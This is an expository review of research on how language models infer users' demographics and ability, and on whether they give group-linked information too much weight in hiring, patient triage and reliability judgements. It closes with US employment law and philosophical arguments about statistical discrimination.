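Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Real conversations rarely come with such labels, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write about 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and a user with a given attribute. They ended each one with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the education of this user is", and recorded the activations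 at the sentence's last token. The probes classified 94% to 98% of the held-out conversations correctly.

In October 2026, Garg, in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this accuracy required a language model at all. Garg trained classifiers on the same conversations using only how often words, pairs of words and short strings of characters appeared:

| Attribute | Probe on activations | Word and character counts |
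|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The differences are all within the margin of error. Word counts do so well because the invented users give themselves away: the instructions had asked for conversations that reflected the attribute. The classifiers also picked up the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained them on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. (The released data did not allow this test for education.)

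The probes' accuracy therefore does not establish that Llama-2-Chat infers who its user is. Garg points out that it does not rule this out either, because a model that represented its user in detail would produce the same high scores. Only conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute could show whether the model makes this inference.

Chen and colleagues also tested the probes on 19 people, who chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed the probes' readings about them. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All the participants had college degrees, 17 of them were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

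Their steering experiment is better evidence, and word counts cannot explain its results. The researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute and steered the model towards contrasting groups, such as users with a college education and users with only some schooling. GPT-4 then had to match each reply to its group. It did so correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with about half by guessing.

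Some of the changes affected content as well as tone. The model first suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. After the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. But the steering directions came from the same role-played conversations as the probes. Steering towards "some schooling" may have made the model imitate the content of those conversations, which GPT-4 would have recognised, without changing any estimate of what the user could understand.

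### Real conversations

Natural conversations reveal less about users than prompts written to include cues to their identity. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts with such deliberate cues. The probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that kind of text. A probe trained on explicit cues may therefore miss whatever the model represents about an ordinary user.

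Here a reading counted as correct if it matched the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user, whether or not that answer was true. The 13 attributes included education and whether the user's reasoning was simple, moderate or sophisticated, which comes close to an estimate of ability. The researchers recorded the activations before asking the question, so the model already held much of the information it would need to answer. This does not show that the model had already made the judgement, or that it would have made one if nobody had asked.

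To test indirectly which gender Llama-3.1 8B assumed a user to be, Choi and colleagues had it write an imaginary biography or obituary of the user after a real conversation. A second model, trained to interpret Llama's activations, gave answers that matched the assumed gender 73% of the time but the user's actual gender only 61% of the time. The activations apparently reflected Llama's assumption better than the user's actual gender, as we would expect if they encode a model of the user. The result covers only gender because Choi and colleagues could not find suitable prompts for the other attributes they tried in these conversations.

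### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of ability itself. They studied three instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote one set of sentences in which users describe themselves as experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in which users describe themselves as novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The expertise vector **e** is the difference between the average activations for the two sets:

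**e = average for expert sentences − average for novice sentences**

To score a new prompt, they took the activations **h** at its last token and measured how far they extend in the direction of **e**:

**expertise score = (h · e) ÷ length of e**

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for experts and (1, −1) for novices. Then **e** is (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A prompt with activations (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. A prompt with activations (6, −2) also scores 2, because the difference between the two prompts' activations, (4, −3), is perpendicular to **e**.

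The score has no natural unit. Résumés scored about 35 in Gemma-2-2B, 67 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.17 in Llama-3-8B, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a model.

To check that the score responds to relevant information, Fuentes and Mueller took 2,000 work questions, 100 for each of 20 occupations, and added a sentence giving the user's profession. In nearly every occupation, the score was higher when the profession matched the question. A carpenter asking about carpentry should score higher than a nurse asking the same question, but the score may also partly reflect how well the profession fits the topic of the prompt.

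### Steering towards expertise

Fuentes and Mueller then added a multiple of the expertise vector while the models answered the questions. The reading level of the answers rose, and it fell when they subtracted the vector. In a second task, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job. There were 111 résumés, each under four names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The models hired this share of the candidates:

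| Model | Steered away from expertise | Not steered | Steered towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The clearest result is for Gemma-2-2B, where steering moved the hiring rate by 25 percentage points in each direction. Llama-3-8B's hiring rate had little room to rise. Gemma-2-9B's had room, but steering the model towards expertise did not change it.

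Large changes to a model's activations can alter its answers regardless of the direction of the change. When Holmov and colleagues added random vectors, 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user changed, as did 27% of Qwen3-8B's. Fuentes and Mueller do not report a comparison with random vectors. General disruption would not easily explain why Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate rose with changes in one direction and fell with changes in the other, but it could account for some of the drop in Gemma-2-9B.

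The steering was also very strong. For the work questions, Fuentes and Mueller usually added or subtracted five times the expertise vector, which is the average difference in activations between a self-described expert and a self-described novice. Mentioning one's race or income presumably changes the activations much less, and the experiment does not show the effect of such a small change.

The vector also may not represent expertise in particular. Fuentes and Mueller built similar vectors for other qualities that employers value, and most of them pointed in much the same direction. Adding the collaboration vector raised Llama-3-8B's hiring rate to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 85.4%. For adaptability, the rates were 100% and 88.5%. Subtracting the expertise vector had a much larger effect, but that may be because the vector was longer. All of these vectors might partly represent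 a general impression of a good candidate.

Llama-3-8B's ordinary decisions add to the doubt. In the Gemma models, accepted candidates had higher expertise scores than rejected ones, as expected, but in Llama-3-8B the rejected candidates scored slightly higher (0.17 against 0.16). Steering Llama-3-8B strongly along the expertise direction could change its decisions, but the direction doesn't seem to explain which candidates the model normally accepts. The evidence is limited because Llama-3-8B rejected only 21 of 444 applications, probably the same five or six résumés under different names.

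### Does identity change the score?

In their main experiment, Fuentes and Mueller added to each work question a sentence stating the user's gender, race, income level, education or age group, either alone or with a relevant profession. They regard gender, race and income as irrelevant to expertise, at least once profession and education are known. Some of the differences between groups were reasonable. Adults scored higher than children in all three models, and graduates scored higher than people who had not attended college in every model except Gemma-2-2B.

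Fuentes and Mueller report that the irrelevant attributes also changed the score. Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender. They conclude that tests of a model's outputs underestimate the associations inside it.

Stating a profession reduced the differences between groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, as the theory of statistical discrimination predicts, but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

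The racial results are weak evidence of hidden bias. The article's text describes differences by race, but according to the figure's caption, the researchers observed no significant differences by gender or race. Each group also had only one label, so the scores may reflect other meanings of the words. Gemma-2-2B's scores separate "White" and "Black", which are also colours, from "Hispanic" and "Asian".

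The pattern in Gemma-2-9B also contradicts familiar stereotypes. When the researchers combined race and gender, Black and Hispanic women had the highest scores, and White men scored considerably lower. The model could still be inferring expertise from identity, since a model can overestimate a group as well as underestimate it. The score could equally be measuring something other than expertise.

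The hiring task does not clearly show hidden bias either. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender, and according to the article's appendix, neither did the expertise scores. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average score was between 34.9 and 35.1 for all four groups. The main text nevertheless describes this as a task where the internal signals differ between groups but the decisions do not.

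Income had a clearer effect on the answers. In all three models, reading level varied with the user's stated income, and high-income users generally got more complex text. This gap appeared only after instruction tuning. But Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users *high* expertise scores, and steering towards expertise makes text more complex. If low-income users still got simpler answers from this model, something other than the expertise score must have been responsible.

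### Newer and larger models

All three models are from 2024 and are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their results may not apply to the models people use now, but larger models do represent information about their users. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in words. The descriptions for Claude models up to Opus 4.6 included users' traits, such as gender or occupation, when the context gave enough clues.

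In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. A false representation of the user, which the model's output never stated, had apparently influenced the reply. The descriptions can include invented details, so the researchers checked them with other methods. The case also concerns the user's language rather than ability.

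### Testing whether the score carries the effect of identity

Identity may change the expertise score, and a large change in the score can alter the output, but these findings don't show that identity affects the output *through* the score. In Gemma-2-9B, income even seems to affect the score and the output in opposite directions. A mediation test, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, could settle the question.

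Researchers would start with two prompts that differ only in the demographic cue and produce different outputs. They would then give one prompt the other's expertise score and leave the rest of its activations alone:

**new activations = old activations + (other prompt's score − own score) × e ÷ length of e**

In the two-number example, suppose the high-income prompt has activations (2, 1) and a score of 2, while the low-income prompt has activations (1, 1) and a score of 1.4. Adding 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the low-income activations gives (1.36, 1.48), which also scores 2. The model still has the information that the user has a low income, but the expertise score now matches the high-income user's.

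If the answers originally differed by 0.6 school grades and now differ by 0.2, the score accounted for about two thirds of the effect. If they still differ by 0.6, income affects the answers in some other way. The researchers would also need to make equally large changes in random directions, to check that these don't close the gap, and along the vectors for qualities such as collaboration, to check that the effect is specific to expertise. They might have to repeat the adjustment at several layers and tokens, since the model could otherwise recover the original difference from the rest of the prompt. The effect of income on reading level would be a good place to start, because the outputs do differ there.

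Yan, Wu and Le (2026) ran the closest existing test, using film recommendations, in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of conversations that were alike except that one contained subtle cues to the user's race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They copied activations from one conversation into the other and found the layers where the cues affected the recommendations. Among the cases where cues changed the recommendations most, larger differences in activations usually accompanied larger changes in the films recommended.

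The researchers then weakened the direction associated with a cue. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the share of films associated with the user's race by 12.8 percentage points in conversations with cues to both race and age, while weakening a random direction made almost no difference. This result comes from their strongest setting, which reverses that part of the activations and makes it four times as large. A mediation test would only remove the difference between the two conversations.

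Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first infer a user's identity. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, and the model recommends films about Black families, it may just be continuing the topic. A test of ability that used subtle cues would also leave it unclear whether the model had inferred the user's identity.

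## Do models rely on group-linked information more than the evidence supports?

A decision that changes with a demographic cue may reflect a stereotype or a sensible response to information. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao told these apart by inventing a population and setting how much weight each piece of information deserved.

The task is to rank patients by how urgently they need treatment, so the results do not measure how models judge ability. But the same method would work for ability, and the results bear on the more general question of whether a model gives a field more weight when the evidence in the prompt shows it is more useful.

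### Swapping one patient's values

The audit has five steps:

1. The researchers assign each simulated patient to one of two groups. The prompt never mentions the groups.
2. They generate 12 numerical fields per patient. Eight are task fields, which always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one group. The researchers choose how much the proxies contribute to true risk, from nothing to about a third of its variation.
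3. The model sees two patients and chooses which one to treat first. In the main test, the prompt also lists 80 earlier patients with their risk scores, so the model could work out which fields matter.
4. The researchers take one of the two patients, the target, and replace only the proxy values. One version uses the values that the target would have had in the first group, and another uses those for the second group.
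5. They compare how often the model chooses the target in the two versions. The difference is the proxy-specific effect, or reliance.

**reliance = share of choices for the target with one group's values − share with the other group's values**

Each version had 99 pairs of patients, each shown in both orders, for a total of 198 choices. If a model chose the target 120 times with one group's values and 78 times with the other's, its reliance would be the difference, 42, divided by 198, or about 21 percentage points.

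Sometimes the swap should change the decision. Suppose the other patient's risk is 1.2, the target's task fields contribute 1.0, and the swap raises the target's proxy value from 0 to 1. If the proxy has a weight of 0.4, the target's risk rises to 1.4, so the target should now go first. If the proxy has no weight, the other patient should still go first.

Wu and Xiao put two other decision-makers through the same swaps for comparison. The full-information reference applies the true rule, so it does not rely on worthless proxies at all. The reference learner, a Bayesian linear regression, estimates a weight for each field from the same 80 examples, which shows how much reliance those examples support. When the gap between a language model's reliance and the reference learner's is larger than chance would explain, Wu and Xiao call it an excess if the model relies more and a shortfall if it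 relies less. Otherwise, they report no resolved difference.

### Four models that barely adjusted

Wu and Xiao first tested the models without examples, using worthless proxies with neutral names such as "inflammation_composite". All four models relied on them, by 20 to 23 points. But Wu and Xiao had told the models in that prompt that higher values meant greater severity, so the models may only have been following instructions.

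The version with 80 examples left that sentence out. The researchers also raised the predictive value of the proxies in steps, which gave these results in percentage points:

| | Worthless proxies | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference learner | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
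| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

When the proxies were useless, the models still moved by 21 to 29 points, while the learner moved by zero on average. As the proxies became more useful, the learner's reliance on them rose by 23 points, while the models' reliance hardly changed.

Wu and Xiao fitted a line relating each model's reliance to the learner's. A slope of 1 would mean that the model adjusted as much as the learner, and a slope of 0 that it did not adjust at all. The pooled slope for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so when the learner's reliance rose by 23 points, the models' rose by about one. A repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave a slope of 0.28, or a rise of about six points, with a wide 95% interval for the slope of 0.05 to 0.53.

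DeepSeek's results show why the reference matters. Its reliance was 24 points when the proxies were worthless and 21 points when they were strong, which an ordinary counterfactual audit would treat as nearly the same finding. But the reference was zero in the first case, so almost all of the 24 points were excess, and 23 in the second, so the 21 points were about right. DeepSeek's reliance was closer to the reference in the second case because the proxies were more useful, not because it had become better at using them.

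The second conclusion is less certain than the first. When Wu and Xiao sampled a later DeepSeek release 20 times per prompt, its reliance was about 17 points with worthless proxies and 16 with strong ones, so it still relied too much on the worthless proxies but now relied too little on the strong ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also often changed its answer when the two patients swapped places in the prompt. Among the pairs where it answered consistently, its excess reliance fell from 24 points to about 3. The proxies seem to have mostly affected decisions that were already unstable.

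Accuracy would have been misleading here. Qwen ranked 15 percentage points more pairs correctly with strong proxies than with worthless ones. But about 12 of those points would have come without any change in its answers, because patients with high proxy values really were at higher risk when the proxies were strong.

### Did the models learn the task at all?

When the proxies were uninformative, the reference learner put the wrong patient first in 2% of pairs, compared with 30% to 38% for the language models. Guessing would give 50%. The models had apparently learned little from the examples about *any* of the fields.

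A model could produce the same pattern by simply adding up all 12 numbers and choosing the patient with the larger total. It would rely on the proxies even if they were worthless. Its reliance would not increase when they became useful, because the researchers used the same patients at every step and changed only what the examples showed about risk. The excess reliance would then come from failing to learn which fields matter and would have nothing to do with the groups.

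The version with six fields gives this explanation some support. GPT-5.6 Terra, which reasoned before answering, misranked only 9% of the pairs and had a reliance of 7 points, while Qwen, which did not reason first, misranked 32% and had a reliance of 20 points. Claude could not work out the weights from a long table of numbers, but when the prompt stated the weight of every field, it made almost no errors and its reliance fell to zero.

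However, poor learning does not fully explain the models' reliance on worthless group-linked proxies. In a test without examples, the four models' error rates were within about two points of each other, but their reliance on these proxies ranged from −1 to 16 points.

In another experiment, Wu and Xiao altered the examples so that the proxies had a correlation of 0.4 with risk but added little to what the task fields already showed. The learner's reliance on the proxies rose by 2 points and Claude's by 12. Claude seems to have responded to the proxies' correlation with risk rather than to how much information they added. A tutor would make the same mistake if it lowered its estimate of a student's ability because of family income when the student's marks already reflected any effect of income.

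### Reading larger numbers as greater need

A stereotype cannot easily explain the main results, because the prompt did not mention the groups and names like "inflammation_composite" do not suggest a particular kind of person. Wu and Xiao propose that the models tended to treat a larger number as a sign of greater need. This tendency would favour the group with higher proxy values, even if the models did not associate those values with any group.

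To test this, they divided each worthless proxy into four bands. One version of the prompt labelled the bands "level 1" to "level 4", and the other gave each band an arbitrary two-letter code. Both contained the same information, but only the levels had an obvious order. Reliance, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
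| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the ordered levels than on the arbitrary codes, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Order probably doesn't fully explain Qwen's result, because its reliance on the arbitrary codes was still 10 points.

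An important gap in the experiment is that the proxies were worthless in both versions. Ignoring a code was always correct, even for a model that did so only because it could not work out what the code meant. If the codes had predicted risk, the same model would have shown a shortfall. A further test could reverse the scale, so that lower numbers meant higher risk, and check whether the models still favoured larger numbers.

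This habit could also affect judgements of ability, because many of the facts that models receive about people are positions on a scale, such as income bands, college tiers and area deprivation scores. A model could treat these positions as levels of ability without any belief about the people who hold them.

### Neighbourhoods, jobs and insurance

Wu and Xiao also renamed the proxies after features of people's neighbourhoods and jobs. Without examples, this reduced reliance on the worthless proxies by 21 points for Claude, 15 for GPT, 9 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. When the proxies were predictive, Claude's reliance on the renamed fields was clearly below the full-information reference, by about 10 to 12 points.

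The new names changed what the numbers meant, which could explain the drop. A high "residential_risk_factor" or "occupation_exposure_score" suggests greater need, while a high "community_health_index" or "neighborhood_care_access" suggests less. If a model interpreted the names literally, they would shift its decision in both directions, and the effects would partly cancel. The models may also have learned to be careful with information about people's social circumstances, but such caution isn't needed to explain the drop.

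The drop disappeared when the prompt included 80 examples, and Claude's reliance on the uninformative renamed fields rose from −1 to 19 points. Its reliance was still 16 points when the researchers constructed the examples so that these fields had no correlation with risk. Claude may have noticed that risk rose with the task fields and assumed that it rose with every other field too.

The final test used hospital records of Black and White American patients with diabetes. Claude had to decide which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. The proxies were how the patient had been admitted and who was paying, two categories with no natural order. The prompt did not mention race. The researchers replaced these categories with ones typical of similar patients of the other race. Their risk rule gave no weight to either category.

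Across 1,200 pairs, the swap changed Claude's choices by 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the reference learner, and the difference could be due to chance. This is only partly reassuring, because the swap left both categories unchanged in more than two thirds of the pairs and rarely moved a patient into or out of the payer group that mattered in the next test.

In that test, the researchers changed the target's insurance from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the US public programme mainly for people with low incomes. They also changed the rule so that Medicaid did predict higher risk. This justified a reliance of 10 points, but Claude's reliance was 40 points.

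A tendency to favour larger numbers cannot explain this, because the insurers are not numbers. Claude may have relied on an association between Medicaid and poor health learned in training, or it may have given the examples too much weight. Wu and Xiao did not test the same change of insurer under a rule that gave Medicaid no weight. If Claude's answer still shifted by 40 points under that rule, the examples could not be the reason. This result is the closest in the study to a stereotype, but it covers only one model and one pair of insurers.

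### The same audit for ability

An audit of ability could use simulated students or job applicants. Researchers would give each person a true skill level and a work sample, such as a test score, that measures the skill with a known reliability, r. They would also assign each person a cue, such as a type of school, and set how much average skill differs by cue.

By the formula for statistical discrimination, the estimates for two people with the same score should then differ by (1 − r) times the difference in average skill:

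| Difference in average skill | No work sample (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 points | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose a model's estimates always differ by 4 points between groups. That gap would be too large in six of the nine cells and too small in the other three. The top row would be the most direct test of a stereotype, because the evidence there supports no gap. The other rows would show whether the model adjusts when the cue is informative.

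The researchers could run the audit once with invented groups and once with real ones. The model could learn about invented groups only from the examples, but for real groups it would also have whatever it learned in training. The examples with real groups could contradict that training, for instance by showing low-income students doing better. A model that weighed the evidence would reverse its estimates, while one with a strong stereotype would change them too little. Keeping the number of fields small would also help, so that a failure to learn the task did not look like bias.

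No published study appears to have run this audit, though several include parts of it. For example, the counselling experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues varied how much information the models received about a student. But the students were invented and had no outcomes, so there was no way to check whether the models' ratings were correct.

### How reliable is this person?

The closest existing test, *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), measures how much models trust a person's reports. In each game, someone draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model was not told this. It had to rate the reporter's reliability on a scale where 1 meant always right and 0.5 meant the report was worthless. Only the description of the reporter changed, for example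 from "a Black male professor" to "a white male professor".

GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, gave exactly 0.5 in 46% of the sessions with Black reporters and 9% of those with White reporters. In the remaining sessions, it rated Black reporters slightly *higher*, at 0.85 against 0.81. Over all sessions, the averages were:

Black reporters: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69

White reporters: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

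The model discarded reports from Black reporters more often than reports from White reporters, by answering 0.5. An audit that dropped those answers as refusals to judge would have missed this larger effect and found a small bias in favour of Black reporters. Nothing in the prompt justified treating the two groups differently. Among the other models, Claude Opus 5 never answered 0.5 and rated Black reporters a little higher, while GPT-5.6 Terra, at its low reasoning setting, discarded reports from White reporters more often.

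Arnold and colleagues then let some of the models play 12 rounds with the same reporter, scored their estimates, and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. Luna's estimates came to follow a standard rule for learning from a record:

**estimated reliability = (true reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2)**

For example, the rule gives 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 after eight true reports out of ten. By the last rounds, the gap between Black and White reporters with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations.

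This is how individuating information should work, and it contrasts with the patient-ranking results. A record of one person's successes and failures is far easier to use than 80 rows of 12 numbers. If the same holds for ability, a model might learn to judge a particular student well from a few marked answers, even if it could not learn from past students' data how predictive family income is. But honesty about the colour of a chip is not a skill, and models may have different associations with honesty than with ability.

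### Groups that do not differ

Models can also start treating groups differently when the groups do not differ and there is no existing stereotype about them. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models fill 40 jobs in an imaginary city. Each time, the model chose among applicants from four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki) and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

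In a hiring game with four types of job, such as well-regarded skilled work and low-status manual work, the researchers scored how strongly models and human players confined each group to particular types. A score of 0 meant each group was spread evenly over all four types, and 2 meant each group was put in only one. Random hiring scored 0.25, human players scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. The jobs each group ended up in generally varied from run to run, so the pattern mostly came from early successes in the game and not from associations with the names.

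*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models showed stronger illusory patterns than people did on three tasks, regardless of which demographic role the prompt gave the models.

The hiring game does not prove that the models believed the groups had different abilities. With a 90% success rate, a model that hires a Tufa doctor will probably see the hire succeed, and it can hire another Tufa next time without reducing its number of successful hires. Sorting people this way is still unfair to the groups. When the researchers lowered the success rate to 10%, repeating the last choice no longer seemed to work, and most models sorted the groups less.

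In a similar game about resettling refugees, the models also sorted people by ethnicity less when they knew each person's age and education. Knowing hair colour and tattoo shape had a smaller effect. The models apparently relied less on ethnicity when they had other facts that seemed relevant, though Gemini and Claude still relied on it somewhat.

### Are models' beliefs about groups accurate?

Most people who ask a model for help don't supply 80 examples. Without them, the model has only its prior assumptions about groups, which should be compared with real differences between those groups. The hiring experiments did not settle whether such assumptions are accurate.

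*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) uses a formula for this in a study of political stereotypes:

**believed average = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × other group's true average**

The belief is accurate if γ (gamma) is zero and exaggerates a real difference if γ is positive. Suppose that two groups of students average 100 and 95 on a test. With γ = 0.5, the model's belief would put the averages at 102.5 and 92.5, doubling the gap. The model would correctly identify the higher-scoring group but rely on the difference more than the evidence supports.

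The available comparisons concern jobs and attitudes, and they mostly find that models exaggerate group differences. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the people that models invented for 41 occupations with US labour statistics, and found that the models exaggerated the gender divide between occupations. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had models answer survey questions as members of the public. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. Models might also exaggerate how much a group label reveals about ability, but neither study tested that.

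Beliefs about ability are harder to check, partly because models are poor at estimating how people perform. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared models' estimates with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school test. When models were asked directly how students would do on each question, their answers had almost no correlation with the real results. They did better when they simulated a class of students whose names suggested different backgrounds. The researchers did not establish whether differences between the simulated students matched real ones or were stereotypes. The test's results are also published by group, so researchers could ask models to predict each group's score and compare the predictions with the data.

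A model can use a belief consistently even if the belief is inaccurate. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Their second estimates were close to what the rules of probability imply, given their other answers. But the test was easy because the models nearly always answered that no nurses perform surgery, which means the surgeon must be the doctor, whatever the share of doctors who are men. In further experiments, the models condemned a person who had reasoned in the same way, so a model's stated opinion about using group information may not reliably indicate whether it uses it.

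Even accurate information can lead to false beliefs about ability. If 900 men and 100 women take a test and 5% of each group do extremely well, the top scorers are 45 men and 5 women. Someone who sees only the top scorers may conclude that men are better at the test. In experiments with 9,002 people, *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* found that participants made this mistake and underestimated members of the smaller group. A model trained on text that mentions mostly successful people could make the same mistake, although the experiments did not involve models.

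When a model can see a student's record, even an accurate belief about group averages should affect its prediction only as much as the student's group adds information to that record. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021) tested how much it adds, using real students and ordinary statistical models. Dropout rates were somewhat higher among minority groups. But once the models had the students' academic records and enrolment details, adding gender, minority status, financial need and whether the student was the first in the family to attend college did not significantly improve the predictions. Including these attributes moved the groups with historically higher dropout rates slightly *down* the ranking of predicted risk. A language model that rated such students as riskier than classmates with the same records would have been adjusting in the wrong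 direction.

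## When should a model ignore identity, and can it be made to?

Even when group membership adds information that a person's record lacks, accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a model should use it. Whether the decision-maker may lawfully use it and whether doing so is fair to the person are separate questions. For example, family income may predict mathematics scores, and no employment law stops a tutor from considering it, but a strong student from a poor family could still reasonably object to getting easier problems because of their family's income.

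### What US employment law forbids

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The word "individual" was decisive in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made its 2,000 female employees contribute 14.84% more to their pensions than comparable men, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. The Court accepted this difference between the sexes but ruled the practice unlawful. Many of the women would die earlier than the average man, and they had taken home less pay with no later benefit to make up for it. The majority wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone it does not fit.

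Chief Justice Burger dissented, arguing that employers should be free to use reliable statistics when they cannot judge the individual, as with how long a worker will live. But he accepted that an employer could not refuse women heavy labour because women are weaker on average, since an individual woman can show that the generalisation is wrong in her case. Applicants can demonstrate most job-related abilities in the same way, so even the dissent gives little support to inferring an applicant's ability from sex.

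Under the same statute, a practice is unlawful if race or sex was a "motivating factor", even if there were also legitimate ones. Employers may not adjust employment test scores or set different cut-offs by group. The statute makes an exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but not for race. These rules protect men and White applicants too, so the preference for women and Black candidates found in recent hiring audits raises the same legal problem as the opposite preference would. Replacing race with a proxy such as a postcode may also be unlawful, because a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group is allowed only if the employer can show that it is job-related and necessary.

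The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, says in its guidance that employers may not base decisions on assumptions about the abilities of racial groups. They also may not reject someone for speech linked to race or ethnicity unless that speech materially interferes with the work. The rule on speech is relevant to models that rate speakers of African American English as less intelligent. But Title VII does not list income or schooling as protected traits, and a chatbot that explains calculus to a student is not making an employment decision. For tutoring, the argument for ignoring identity has to rest mostly on fairness.

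### Can an accurate generalisation wrong someone?

Ignoring group averages can make a judgment less accurate. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) illustrates this with a problem from a CIA training text. A pilot who identifies planes correctly 80% of the time reports a Cambodian fighter in an area where 15% of the fighters are Cambodian and the rest are Vietnamese. Out of 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and mistake 17 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The report therefore has a 41% chance of being right, but someone who ignored the base rate (how common each kind of plane is) would put it at 80%.

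Gendler then applies the same reasoning to people. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, one of very few Black members of the Cosmos Club in Washington, hosted a dinner there. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were Black, so her guess reflected the base rate, although the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. Gendler concludes that it seems impossible to be "both rational and equitable" in a society structured by race.

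*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) disputes this conclusion. People who have absorbed an association do not always activate it, and they can arrange their surroundings to keep it inactive. Removing demographic cues from a language model's prompt would be a similar strategy.

Others deny that good statistics are enough to excuse the belief. In *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, Basu (2018) argues that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, even if the belief is not irrational. An unjust world may supply plenty of evidence for an objectionable belief. One of Basu's examples is concluding from someone's race that they tip badly. It is unclear whether this argument extends to models, because it is about what people owe each other and a model may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

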